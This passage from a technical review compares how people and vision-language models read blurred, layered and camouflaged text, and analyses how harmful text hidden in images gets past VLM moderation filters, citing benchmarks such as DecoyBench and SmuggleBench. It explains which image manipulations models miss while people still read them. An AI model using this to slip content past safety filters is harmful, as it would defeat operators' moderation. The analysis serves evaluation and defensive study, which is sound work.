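People rely on coarse strokes when a letter is small and on its edges when it is large, so the last column of the table varies with letter size. The table fits the measured range cited in *Higher-contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013), which runs from 1.7 cycles per letter for letters of 0.16 degrees to 7.7 for letters of 16 degrees. An earlier conference abstract, *Letter identification is not scale invariant!*, reports the same two-thirds power for several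 fonts and for Chinese characters. Chung and colleagues measured similar exponents, between 0.56 and 0.63, with filtered letters.

The common statement that people read with 2 to 4 cycles per letter is therefore true only for a limited range of letter sizes. By the formula, that range is about 0.3 to 2.6 degrees for Courier. Ten-point type at arm's length is slightly smaller than this.

Results for words are similar. In *The processing of spatial frequencies through time in visual word recognition*, Bertrand Pilon and Arguin (2024) showed 16 adults filtered words in noise for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick the right word out of four. To get half of the answers right, people needed a contrast of 12 to 13 per cent when the word contained frequencies around 3.5 or 7.1 cycles per letter, and about 18 per cent at 1.7 or 14.1.

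The size effect also helps explain why people can read some words only when they step back. Stepping back makes each letter smaller to the eye and shifts the channel towards coarser detail in the letter. Fine clutter that interfered with the letter at close range may then fall outside the channel.

Researchers disagree about what the channel is. Solomon and Pelli treat it as a single filter in the visual system. Chung and colleagues argue that we don't need to assume such a filter. They start from the contrast sensitivity function, a curve that shows how faint a grating people can detect at each frequency. Sensitivity peaks at a few cycles per degree and falls off on both sides. Chung and colleagues passed letters through a measured human curve, added noise, and calculated the best possible guess about each letter. The calculation closely matched the results of their three observers. On this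 account, people use all the information that reaches them, and the narrow band is where informative detail and good sensitivity overlap.

The two accounts differ most when noise covers the usual band. A reader with a fixed filter would have to keep using that band, whereas a flexible reader could switch to a cleaner one. According to Young and Smithson, Majaj and colleagues found that people kept using the same band despite the noise, while later work by Oruc and Landy suggested that they can switch, though not always to the best band. What matters for safety filters is that both accounts imply that noise far from the usual band does little harm to human readers.

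### How much blur readers tolerate

Blur removes high frequencies, so it tests how much fine detail reading requires. Legge and colleagues asked people to read aloud lines of text that drifted across a television screen behind a sheet of ground glass, and set the amount of blur by changing the distance between the glass and the screen. Reading speed rose with the available detail up to 2 cycles per character and then levelled off, regardless of character size. Legge, Rubin and Luebker (1987) point out in *Psychophysics of reading V. The role of contrast in normal vision* that people can also read text quickly when a filter leaves only one octave of frequencies.

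People can recognise single letters through more blur than that. In *Spatial-frequency cutoff requirements for pattern recognition in central and peripheral vision*, Kwon and Legge (2011) showed 18 students blurred letters for 150 milliseconds each. The blur filter's cutoff is the frequency at which it halves the contrast. The students named 80 per cent of lower-case letters correctly with a cutoff of 0.90 cycles per letter, and 80 per cent of capitals with a cutoff of 1.14. When the letters appeared ten degrees below the point of gaze, the students needed cutoffs of 1.06 for lower-case letters and 1.36 for capitals to do as well.

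People could apparently name letters that were too blurred to read at full speed. Kwon and Legge (2012) re-examined this in *Spatial-frequency requirements for reading revisited*, using the same type of filter for both tasks and flashing sentences one word at a time. Reading speed levelled off at about 1.4 cycles per letter, well below the earlier figure of 2. Much of the difference may come from definitions. The 1985 figure marks the frequency at which the glass reduced contrast to 37 per cent. Legge and colleagues state that contrast fell to one half at 0.76 of that frequency, so the earlier figure would be about 1.5 if it were defined at half contrast. The studies also measured letter size differently, one by the spacing of the characters and the other by the height of a lower-case x.

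A cutoff of 0.9 cycles per letter leaves roughly the detail of a grid two samples wide and two high. If each sample could only be black or white, the grid would have 16 possible patterns, too few for 26 letters. People must therefore be using shades of grey, and telling shades apart requires contrast. Kwon and Legge (2013) measured the lowest contrast at which seven people could detect a letter and the lowest at which they could name it. Naming sharp lower-case letters required 1.41 times as much contrast as detecting them, and naming the most blurred letters required 8.93 times as much. The ratio began to climb when the cutoff fell below about 1.5 cycles per letter.

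Text that is both blurred and faint can therefore be unreadable even if people could cope with either problem alone. Kwon and Legge found the same pattern in a mathematical model of a reader that makes the best possible use of the information human contrast sensitivity lets through. They attribute the need for contrast to the letters themselves, which look more alike when blurred. A VLM would face the same loss of information.

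Blurred letters also take longer to recognise. Kwon, Liu and Chien (2016), in *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time*, showed people large letters through a small window that followed their gaze. With more blur, people had to move the window more often before they could name the letter. In a separate test, they needed to see blurrier letters for longer. People scrolling past a blurred caption may therefore miss text they could read if they looked longer.

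These thresholds give a rough check on whether resizing destroys text for people. In the shrunken cake-sale notice, each letter of the small print gets about 6.6 pixels, enough for 3.3 cycles per letter, more than twice the 1.4 that fast reading requires. A person could probably still read the shrunken file, so if a model can't, the loss has to occur after resizing. However, the person should view the file at a suitable size, because larger letters can need more samples. Legge and Cheung (2004), in *Psychophysics of reading*, note that 4 by 4 samples per character are enough for tiny letters, but large ones can need more than 20 by 20. Anyone who compares people with a model on low-resolution text should therefore record how large the pixels looked.

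### Object recognition by people and networks

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) used critical-band masking to compare 14 people with 76 neural networks at naming the object in a photograph. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and covered 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck.

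The team cropped each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, turned it grey and cut its contrast to 20 per cent, which left room in the brightness range for noise. They then added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Together with the noise-free pictures, this made 29 conditions. The participants, recruited online, each completed 1,100 trials, including 50 for practice, and had unlimited time to click one of 16 category buttons. The networks chose from the same 16 categories. They included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, and their training methods varied widely.

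For each band, the team found the noise strength that brought accuracy down to 50 per cent. They converted these strengths into a sensitivity score from 0 to 4, where each step stands for a halving of the noise, and fitted a bell curve:

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the number of octaves above the lowest band, $A$ is the height of the curve and $\mu$ is its centre. The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height, which is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves.

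The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as the classic figure for letters. The network channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98. The paper's summary gives the network channels as "2-4 times" the human width, but the widest was about six times as wide. Each octave is a doubling of frequency, so the human channel covered a twofold range of frequencies, the narrowest network channel about a fivefold range, and the widest about a 63-fold range.

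The bandwidth measurement is coarse. The bands are one octave apart, so very few points determine the shape of a curve one octave wide, and the second decimal of "1.00" means little. The noise also has a maximum strength, and every band in which the observer withstands that maximum gets a score of zero. An observer that is more sensitive to noise in general will have fewer zeros, which can make the fitted curve wider. The bandwidths may therefore reflect overall sensitivity to noise as well as the range of frequencies a network uses.

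Low-contrast grey pictures are also less familiar to these networks than to people. Without the usual adjustment of brightness and contrast to match the training images, only 20 of the 76 networks got more than half of the noise-free pictures right. But the networks made errors under low- and high-frequency noise that did not affect people, and this practical finding does not depend on the curve or its width.

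### Shape, texture and adversarial training

Networks and people also differ in how much they rely on shape. In an earlier experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, observers classified pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of these pictures that an observer classifies by shape, and people score 0.99. Subramanian and colleagues gave the same pictures to their 76 networks, and most scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks scored higher.

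Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29 per cent of the variation in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51 per cent. These networks learned to name objects, and texture often helps to identify an animal or a piece of furniture. Letters are defined by shape, so a VLM that learns to transcribe text has to learn their shapes. Its shape bias for cats and elephants may therefore be a poor predictor of how it reads.

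Adversarial training is a common defence against the calculated perturbations described earlier. The developer perturbs the training images and trains the network to classify them correctly. Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network, ResNet-50, trained with increasingly strong perturbations. As the training got stronger, the network withstood more attacks but lost some accuracy on clean images. Its channel also widened, moving further from the human width, but not over the whole range of strengths, which went up to 5. The widest channel belonged to a version trained at strength 1.

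Because these versions differed only in their training, the training probably caused the widening. It is much less clear whether channel width affects robustness. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties explained 66 per cent of the variation in accuracy under attack, but networks with wider channels were more robust. Across all 76 networks, channel width had no significant relation to robustness. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrower channels might make networks more robust, though they say they have not established cause. Testing this would require an experiment that narrows a network's channel without changing the rest of its training.

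Adversarial training made ResNet-50 better at resisting calculated perturbations but more sensitive to ordinary noise in frequency bands that people ignore. Using it to defend a filter could therefore make the filter more vulnerable to that noise.

### Noise outside the human band

If a network's channel extends beyond the human one, noise in the region between them should harm the network and spare people. The bell curve shows how large the difference could be. At a distance of $d$ octaves from the centre, the height of a curve $w$ octaves wide, relative to its peak, is

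$$2^{-4(d/w)^2}$$

One octave from the centre, the human curve ($w = 1$) drops to 6 per cent of its peak. A network curve is at 59 per cent if $w = 2.3$ and at 84 per cent if $w = 4$. These percentages are relative sensitivities, not error rates, and they assume that both curves have the same centre. If the centres differ, the range of frequencies in which only the network is impaired is wider on one side.

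The evidence for this prediction is stronger for people than for networks. The claim about people is well supported for letters, since letter experiments locate the channel precisely by finding noise that does not interfere. The claim about networks rests mainly on the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, and the data that produced its curves cannot also serve as an independent test of them. That experiment also used photographs of objects, so its results may not apply to letters. People can still recognize a bear when noise hides its fur, but losing a small detail can change which letter they see, as when an "e" loses its crossbar and looks like a "c".

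An experiment with VLMs supports part of the claim about networks. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) first measured how well models detect faint patterns at each frequency. They then asked the models to classify photographs with noise added in one band at a time, keeping the amount of noise the same in every band. In both models they report on, which are different sizes of InternVL3, noise harmed classification most at the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. Removing those frequencies from the photographs also did the most harm. A simple detection test therefore partly predicted each model's weak points. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show that people would have coped with the same pictures.

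None of the studies cited here tests the full prediction on text, with people and a VLM transcribing the same words in the same noise. If the prediction holds, the affected images would belong in the gap region. The region's size would depend on how the filter prepares its images, because resizing removes the highest frequencies, and any noise in them, before the model receives the image.

### Contrast sensitivity in newer models

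Two studies from 2025 compare newer models with the human contrast sensitivity function. Both address an earlier stage of vision, the detection of faint patterns, and neither involves letters.

In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the image encoders of 45 models. Most were foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections and then adapt to many tasks. The team gave each encoder a plain grey image and the same image with a faint pattern, then calculated the angle between the two sets of numbers it produced. An angle of zero means that the encoder did not register the pattern. If an encoder worked like human vision, all patterns that people can barely detect would produce about the same small angle.

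None of the encoders the paper shows in detail followed the human curve, though DINOv2 was most sensitive at middle frequencies, as people are. OpenCLIP, an open version of an encoder type common in VLMs, responded very unevenly across frequencies. The encoders agreed with people most on contrast masking, where one pattern makes another harder to detect. The comparison depends on an assumed viewing distance, because an encoder has no visual angle. Cai and colleagues chose 60 pixels per degree and acknowledge that a different choice would shift the results along the frequency scale.

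They also modified the encoders to accept finer brightness steps than an ordinary image file can store, because the steps in such a file are often larger than the smallest differences people can detect. A filter that takes ordinary files as input will never receive some of the faintest patterns in this test.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues treated the whole VLM as the observer. They showed eight small open models patches of filtered noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether the image contained a pattern. From the share of "yes" answers at each contrast $c$, they fitted a psychometric function, a curve that gives the chance of a particular response at each strength of the stimulus:

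$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the curve's position and steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the model outputs "yes" half the time, and sensitivity is one divided by the threshold.

The resulting curves varied greatly in shape, and their correlation with the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Both extremes came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, where the smaller model had the higher correlation. No model matched the human curve in both shape and overall level. Many models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high frequencies.

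The wording of the question changed the results. The team used 25 versions, such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" and "Is there a discernible pattern on the image?", and the InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers between versions. A model's answer to a yes-or-no question also depends on both what it detects and how readily it says "yes". The formula makes this problem worse because it assumes that a model never answers "yes" to a blank image. Letter experiments avoid the problem by making people choose among 26 letters. A filter that asks a VLM for a yes-or-no verdict on a post has the same problem, because a "no" may reflect the wording of the prompt as much as what is in the picture.

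None of these studies measures a letter channel in a current VLM. Subramanian and colleagues tested object classifiers that predate today's VLMs, Cai and colleagues tested encoders without a language model, and Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested VLMs with at most 8 billion parameters on a task that required no reading. The closest evidence on current models is the search experiment with blurred letters described earlier, which indicates that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 can use coarse detail when nothing else is available. It would take a masking experiment with letters to find out which frequencies they rely on when they read sharp text, and whether that band moves with letter size as it does in people.

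## Text that people read and vision-language models do not

No one has yet run a masking experiment with letters on a current VLM, but several teams have shown people and models the same unusual, harmless text and compared the transcriptions. Their images test whether a viewer can separate layers, by reading text beneath other text or a busy pattern, and join fragments, by recognising a letter or an object from scattered pieces. People do both well when they can take their time, but models often fail, even when the letters are large.

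### Separating layers

In 2006 Aude Oliva, Antonio Torralba and Philippe Schyns described hybrid images, which combine the fine detail of one picture with the coarse detail of another. Viewers see the finely detailed picture up close and the coarse one from across the room. With text, this fits how the letter channel shifts with size, as people use the edges of large letters and the coarse strokes of small ones. A reader can therefore switch between layers by moving closer or farther away.

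İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested models on hybrid images made of words. Each of the 300 images in their test set, DecoyBench, shows one text in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading in the same place. In one image the sharp text is "SORRY ROBOT" and the soft text is "HAPPY HUMAN". The two texts in an image have the same number of words and letters, and average about 17 characters.

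Ten people and six models transcribed the images at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model received two prompts in separate trials. The plain prompt asked for all the text in the image, and the guided prompt explained that there were two layers and asked for both. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole text exactly.

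| Percentage read correctly | Sharp text, 512 px | Soft text, 512 px | Sharp text, 64 px | Soft text, 64 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Models, plain prompt | 80.3–98.7 | 0 | 0 | 93.7–100 |
| Models, guided prompt | 94.0–99.7 | 0–1.0 | 0 | 95.0–100 |

Shrinking the image to 64 pixels removes the thin outlines but keeps the broad shading, because each pixel in the small image averages a block of 64 pixels in the large one. The models then read the soft text about as well as people do. The large image contains the same soft text in at least as much detail, plus the sharp text. The models can evidently read the soft text by itself but miss it when sharp outlines are also present. Telling them about the second layer made almost no difference. With the guided prompt, the best model read 3 of the 300 soft texts correctly.

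The models failed in different ways. Under the guided prompt, the Gemini models returned nearly two texts per image on average (1.99 and 1.87), but the second was almost always wrong. The Claude models returned 1.02 and 1.03, usually reporting only the sharp text. Most of the wrong second texts were unrelated to the image, but some answers began with a few correct letters of the soft text and ended with a guess, so part of the signal had got through. In either case, an operator who saw only the transcript would find fluent text and no sign that anything was missing.

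The human readers worked under easy conditions. They had no limit on time or viewing distance, and they were told that an image might contain more than one text. They also saw images at both sizes. Anyone who saw the small version of an image first would already have known its soft text when they saw the large one, so 96.3 per cent may be a little high for people who come across such a picture unprepared.

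### Characters hidden in a background

Shrinking an image in DecoyBench both reduces its size and removes the outlines, and İncidelen and colleagues did not test the soft text alone at full size. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two effects in *SMSP*. They hid digits, English letters and words, and Chinese characters in textures and realistic scenes, and also showed the models the same characters in plain black on white.

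Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 88 to 98 per cent of the plain characters, but only 1 to 29 per cent of those hidden in textures and 3 to 5 per cent of those hidden in scenes. Ten people read at least 99 per cent of both hidden types. The prompt told the models that the image contained something to find, so a missing hint does not explain the failures. The team had discarded 5.5 per cent of the images because their characters were unrecognisable. This makes sense in a study of text that people can read, but the human score was therefore measured only on images already judged recognisable.

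Tu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing fine detail without shrinking the images. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, read only 13 per cent of the hidden characters in the original images. When they also gave it copies of the same size with the fine detail removed, it read 43 per cent of the large characters, 89 per cent of the medium ones and 91 per cent of the small ones.

All ten participants removed the detail themselves by squinting or moving back from the screen, without being told to. When the same ten people had only one second per image, their accuracy fell to 60 per cent. Many of these images therefore belong in the gap region only if the viewer stops to look rather than scrolling past.

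An earlier paper, *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), tested 11 models on 112 images, half of which contained hidden words. No model found more than 2 per cent of the words in the full-size images. Even when asked about the hidden word by name, no model confirmed more than about 5 per cent of them. Confirming a word is easier than finding it, so the hidden words seem to have had almost no influence on the answers. After the images were shrunk, the models read 91 to 100 per cent of the words.

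Shrinking the images does not help every model. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) tested a smaller model with 2 billion parameters on the same 112 images, and shrinking them lowered its score from 17.0 to 2.7 per cent.

### Joining fragments

*Visible Yet Unreadable* tested nine models on 100 four-character Chinese idioms with parts of different characters swapped, and on 100 eight-letter English words with the two halves of each word printed on top of each other in different colours. Ten native readers of each script scored 100 per cent. No model scored above 5.2 per cent on the idioms or 20 per cent on the words.

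Only the idioms test the joining of fragments. In the English words every letter is complete, and the difficulty is in separating two overlapping layers. Some words were much easier for the models than others. They recognised "keyboard" 55.6 per cent of the time and never recognised "hardware", although the human readers noticed no such difference. The paper attributes the hard cases to strokes that overlap or collide, which would fit the results on layers.

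These numbers need some care. The paper gives the human score as a flat 100 per cent, without the confidence intervals and breakdown by item that its methods section promises. It also credits GPT-5 with drafting the text and Claude Code with helping to implement the experiments. A more serious gap is the lack of model scores on the same idioms in ordinary print. The two LLaVA models, which are small and open, matched less than 1 per cent of the Chinese text even by a lenient measure, so they may not read Chinese at all. (That makes it surprising that another LLaVA model read 91 per cent of the shrunken words in *SemVink*, half of which were in non-Latin scripts.)

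The missing control matters less for the stronger models. GPT-5.2 read 89 per cent of the plain characters, many of them Chinese, in the test by Tu and colleagues. Its predecessor, GPT-5, got no more than 5 per cent of the altered idioms right, and ignorance of the script is unlikely to explain that.

The most careful experiment on fragments, reported in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025), used pictures of everyday objects, such as a boot or a lamp, instead of text. The researchers reduced each object's outline to separate marks, which were either short lines that followed the outline or dots, which have no direction. The number of marks ranged from 12 to 100 per cent of the maximum that fitted along the outline without overlapping.

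Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and chose one of 12 categories. The same task went to 1,038 vision models. Some answered as they were, through the categories they already knew. The team also gave every model a readout, a simple classifier trained on 120 other fragmented pictures at each level. With $x$ as the percentage of marks shown, human accuracy roughly followed

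$$\text{accuracy} = 0.29 \ln x - 0.51$$

The corresponding lines for the models were much flatter:

| Marks shown (per cent) | People | Models as they were | Models with a trained readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35 | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100 | 83% | 15% | 44% |

These are values from the fitted lines, and individual models scattered widely around them. Guessing would give 8 per cent. With very few marks, people did no better than models with a readout, but people gained far more from each additional mark. Both people and models did better with lines than with dots, so the models make some use of a fragment's direction.

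GPT-4o, the only general-purpose VLM in the comparison, performed almost as well as the human participants without any extra training. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o because it had no time limit, while people had a fifth of a second. Still, a VLM released in 2024 could piece together a fragmented outline.

### Input resolution

A model may miss text because it gets too few pixels or tokens for each letter. *Hawkeye* measured the letter height at which accuracy begins to drop. On computer-generated eye charts, most models tested kept at least 90 per cent character accuracy until the letters were about 5 pixels high. On text that volunteers had filmed while walking backwards, accuracy began to drop at about 20 pixels. The filmed text was also blurred, compressed or tilted, and those problems do more harm when the letters are small.

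This explains some failures on distant signs and small print. It does not show that all of them are in the gap region, because *Hawkeye* took the correct text from a sharp close-up and did not ask people to read the distant frames.

Resolution is a poor explanation for the failures in DecoyBench. Even if all 17 characters of a typical text stood on a single line, each would be 30 pixels wide in the large image. With the patch size that Anthropic publishes, and assuming that the software does not enlarge small images first, the large image fills 361 patches and the small one 9. The Claude models read the soft text in the small image, at about two characters per patch, but failed on the large image, which has about 40 times as many patches. In the earlier probe experiment on small print, more text survived when there were more tokens per letter, but the extra tokens did not help here.

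The results for characters hidden in textures are also evidence against low resolution as the cause of the models' failures. Five of the six models read small characters far better than large ones, whereas a shortage of pixels would make small characters harder to read.

### Contour dominance

According to this explanation, sharp contours dominate the model's processing at the expense of coarser letters. DecoyBench supports this because the soft text became readable when the outlines disappeared. The filtered images of Tu and colleagues also support it because the images stayed the same size.

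Tu and colleagues also measured attention, which shows the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, in CLIP, a vision encoder of a type common in VLMs. On plain images, nearly all of the highest-attention regions lay on the characters. On images with hidden characters, 59.6 per cent did, rising to 73.7 per cent when the team filtered out fine detail. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same trend. Attention maps are weaker evidence than the reading scores, because more than half of the high-attention regions were on the characters even when models could not read them.

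Models do not always favor fine detail, however. In *Hawkeye*, small Qwen models tended to focus on the largest print in a frame and skip the fine print around it. After training on blurred footage, they shifted attention towards the fine print, and they tended to transcribe more words in frames where the shift was larger. Models may read the most conspicuous text, such as the sharp text in DecoyBench or the brand name on a food package, and then stop.

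If VLMs also have the wide frequency channels that Subramanian and colleagues found in object classifiers, this kind of competition would be more likely. Tu and colleagues noticed that the fine background drew their human participants' eyes at first too, until they squinted or moved back. A model that makes a single pass can't change its view in this way, and asking it to imagine squinting hardly helps. With such a prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on characters in textures rose from 16.7 to 17.5 per cent.

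### Missing grouping ability

*Visible Yet Unreadable* concludes that models lack the ability to divide writing into parts and put the parts together correctly. GPT-4o's results are a problem for the general version of this claim, because the model came close to human performance on fragmented objects but read at most 0.7 per cent of the altered idioms.

Two differences between the tasks could explain this. GPT-4o had 12 options in the object task, whereas an idiom requires four exact characters out of thousands. The altered idioms also join each piece to part of a different character, in addition to scattering the pieces, and the result can look like a real but wrong character. A reader has to reject that grouping before finding the right one, so the idiom task may also involve competition between a misleading whole and its parts.

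Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, found that grouping is several abilities rather than one. They tested 45 models on four tasks, including picking the odd colour out of three and naming an object from its silhouette. A model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. On silhouettes, 34 of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched people in which pictures they got wrong as closely as people matched each other. A solid silhouette has no gaps to fill and nothing on top of it, so a high score on that task does not predict success on broken or layered text.

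### Encoder training

Lonnqvist and colleagues found that the amount of training data predicted success on fragmented objects much better than network design did. The correlation between the number of training images and accuracy was 0.81, and only models trained on billions of images came near human performance. Large training sets differ from small ones in more than size, so the correlation alone does not establish the cause.

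Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, which reports an experiment on a single network. The network had already learned to fill in hidden parts of photographs. They trained one copy further on 100,000 ordinary photographs, and another on versions of the same photographs that kept much of the texture but lost the layout of the objects. They then tested both copies on completing a shape whose edges were partly missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the completed edges and the expected ones was 0.52 for the copy trained on ordinary photographs and 0.26 for the other.

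The copies differed only in their training images, so those images changed how well the network completed contours. The team trained one copy of each kind, and neither copy had anything to do with reading. A network that fills in contours also does not necessarily recognize objects the way people do. In the silhouette test, the two networks trained to restore hidden parts of images shared fewer of people's mistakes than any other encoder.

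Training could explain failures on layered text if few training images contain two texts in the same place with labels for both, but the evidence for this is thin. Tu and colleagues trained a small VLM on 2,500 of their own images, and it got better at similar images but hardly improved on other hidden patterns.

A probe could show where the soft text gets lost. If a simple classifier could recover the soft letters from the encoder's output while the sharp text was present, the encoder would have preserved them, and the problem would be in how the language model uses that output. If the classifier could not recover them, the encoder would probably be the source of the problem. None of these studies ran that test on layered text.

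### Language guessing

A language model can complete a text from very little evidence, which helps with a smudged word but causes errors when the guess replaces what is on the page. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five open VLMs with two traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered individual characters, every VLM's transcription moved further from the displayed text than either traditional system's did, in both languages, evidently because the VLMs' predictions about the text influenced their transcriptions.

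The same tendency may explain an odd result in *Visible Yet Unreadable*. When the prompt included the hint that the picture showed a four-character idiom, the average similarity between the answer and the correct idiom fell for most of the stronger models. For Claude Opus 4.1, it fell from 15.5 to 1.8 per cent. A model given the hint may answer with a familiar idiom that shares no characters with the picture, whereas a model without it reports whichever characters it can make out. But for GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the hint raised the share of fully correct answers to 5 per cent, so a guess is sometimes right.

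Guessing explains the form of many errors, such as the unrelated second texts in DecoyBench. It does not explain why the models missed the soft text, which they transcribed almost perfectly from the small images. Of the five explanations, contour dominance has the best support for layered text, because reading recovered when two experiments removed the competing detail. There is no comparable experiment for fragmented text, where failures could come from grouping, training, guessing or a mixture.

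### Readers and models not yet tested

Ten readers are too few to establish legibility with much precision. If $n$ people all read an image correctly, the lowest legibility that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If all ten readers read an image correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of readers can read it. In DecoyBench only two readers saw each image, so even when both read it correctly, the lower bound is 22 per cent. The averages over 300 images are much more precise, but they come from the same ten people. To show with the same confidence that at least nine readers in ten can read a particular image, 29 people would have to read it without a mistake.

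All three human tests on text (DecoyBench, *Visible Yet Unreadable* and the main test by Tu and colleagues) also measured what people can read, not what they read in passing. The one-second trials are the only indication of how large that difference may be, and their participants had already taken the untimed test. If they saw some of the same images again, 60 per cent is an overestimate.

Each test also covers a narrow range of images. DecoyBench uses only English text in one lettering style and does not vary the contrast between the layers. *Visible Yet Unreadable* uses one type of alteration for English and three closely related ones for Chinese. A model that fails on one style may succeed on another, so these scores do not estimate how often models miss readable text in general.

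None of the tests on layered or fragmented text includes each company's strongest current model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were leading models in 2025 but have since been replaced, and DecoyBench used small and mid-range models. The evidence on stronger models is informal. The design magazine Dezeen (2026) reproduced screenshots from the designer of the lettering style used in DecoyBench. In them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 (in its slower reasoning mode) received an image that people read as "sleep early". Both models answered "binge shows", the sharp text.

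Users of the forum Hacker News had mixed results. One reported that GPT-5.6 found the soft text after a hint that there was a second text, that Gemini found part of it and that Claude found none. Another posted a reply in which GPT-5.6 Sol gave both texts correctly. But the image was the designer's published example, and the model named the lettering style in its reply, so it may have recognised the example instead of reading it. A third user found the soft text hard to read, so legibility also varies between people.

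Of these studies, only *Hawkeye* includes a model from autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was among the strongest models on filmed text, though it returned nothing for 7.4 per cent of the frames with letters 20 pixels high or smaller. On the eye charts, it read 27 per cent of the characters correctly at a height of 4 pixels. *Hawkeye* allowed each model one pass over each image and notes that models do substantially better when they can reason step by step about what they see, which takes one to seven minutes per image. It does not test superimposed or recombined text, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra would read the soft words in DecoyBench.

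## What moderation filters do with text they fail to read

When a filter fails to read text, moderation fails only if the missed words break the operator's rules, the audience can read them, and no other part of the system stops the post. Missing the line about cake tins in the village notice does no harm, because the line breaks no rule. Published tests give a model images that contain harmful text and count how many it lets through. They mostly cover the first condition, partly cover the second and leave out the third.

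That count mixes two kinds of error:

| | The model flags the post | The model passes the post |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the words | Correct decision | Error of judgement |
| It does not read the words | Correct verdict on other grounds | Error of reading |

A tester needs the model's transcription as well as its verdict to tell whether the model failed to read the text or read it and allowed it. The tester also needs to know how the model treats the same words in ordinary print. If it would have passed them anyway, the reading failure didn't change the outcome.

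### Errors of reading and errors of judgement

SmuggleBench, the test set that Li and colleagues built for *Making MLLMs Blind*, has 1,700 images with harmful text, 1,100 from the web and the rest computer-generated. Three annotators checked each image, and the team kept it if at least two agreed that the content was clear. The team then gave six models a short prompt to transcribe any text and label the image safe or unsafe, and recorded both the transcription and the verdict.

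The published results give the share of images that each model judged safe, $S$, and the share that it transcribed, $T$, but not the overlap. The overlap has a minimum, though, because the two shares often add up to more than 100 per cent:

$$\text{both} \geq S + T - 100$$

| Model | Judged safe (%) | Transcribed (%) | Both, at least (%) | Share of transcribed images judged safe, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
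| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 21.6 | 20.2 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 36.5 | 21.0 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 91.9 | 29.7 | 21.6 | 73 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 87.7 | 31.2 | 18.9 | 61 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 90.2 | 29.1 | 19.3 | 66 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 90.4 | 31.1 | 21.5 | 69 |

GPT-5 failed to read the text correctly in about four-fifths of the images it passed. But it also passed at least 94 per cent of the images it had transcribed, so better reading alone might have changed few of its verdicts. Every other model passed more than half of the images it had transcribed.

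Part of the reason is that 300 of the images were designed to test judgement. Their text is fairly legible, but its presentation disguises the meaning. Of the other 1,400 images, which are hard to read, GPT-5 transcribed 9.9 per cent and passed 98.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, it passed at least 85 per cent of the images it could read. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the minimum is only 33 per cent, so failure to read the text may have been a larger part of its problem.

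The figures in the table give equal weight to nine categories of different sizes. When each image counts equally instead, GPT-5 transcribed about 15 per cent of the images and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 28 per cent, and the minimum overlap is about 14 per cent for both. The transcription measure is also crude, because an answer counts if it contains every character of the target text in any order. "Silent" would pass as a transcription of "listen". A long wrong answer in English could pass by accident, and an answer with one wrong letter could fail.

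SmuggleBench has no plain-text control, which makes the errors of judgement hard to explain. The prompt named four kinds of harm but gave no policy defining them. GPT-5 may have misunderstood the words it transcribed, or it might have judged the same words safe even in ordinary print. There is a control for false alarms, but Li and colleagues report it for only one of the six models, Qwen3-VL 235B. That model flagged 1.5 per cent of 1,700 harmless images and 9.6 per cent of the harmful ones, so it was responding to something in the harmful images, though weakly.

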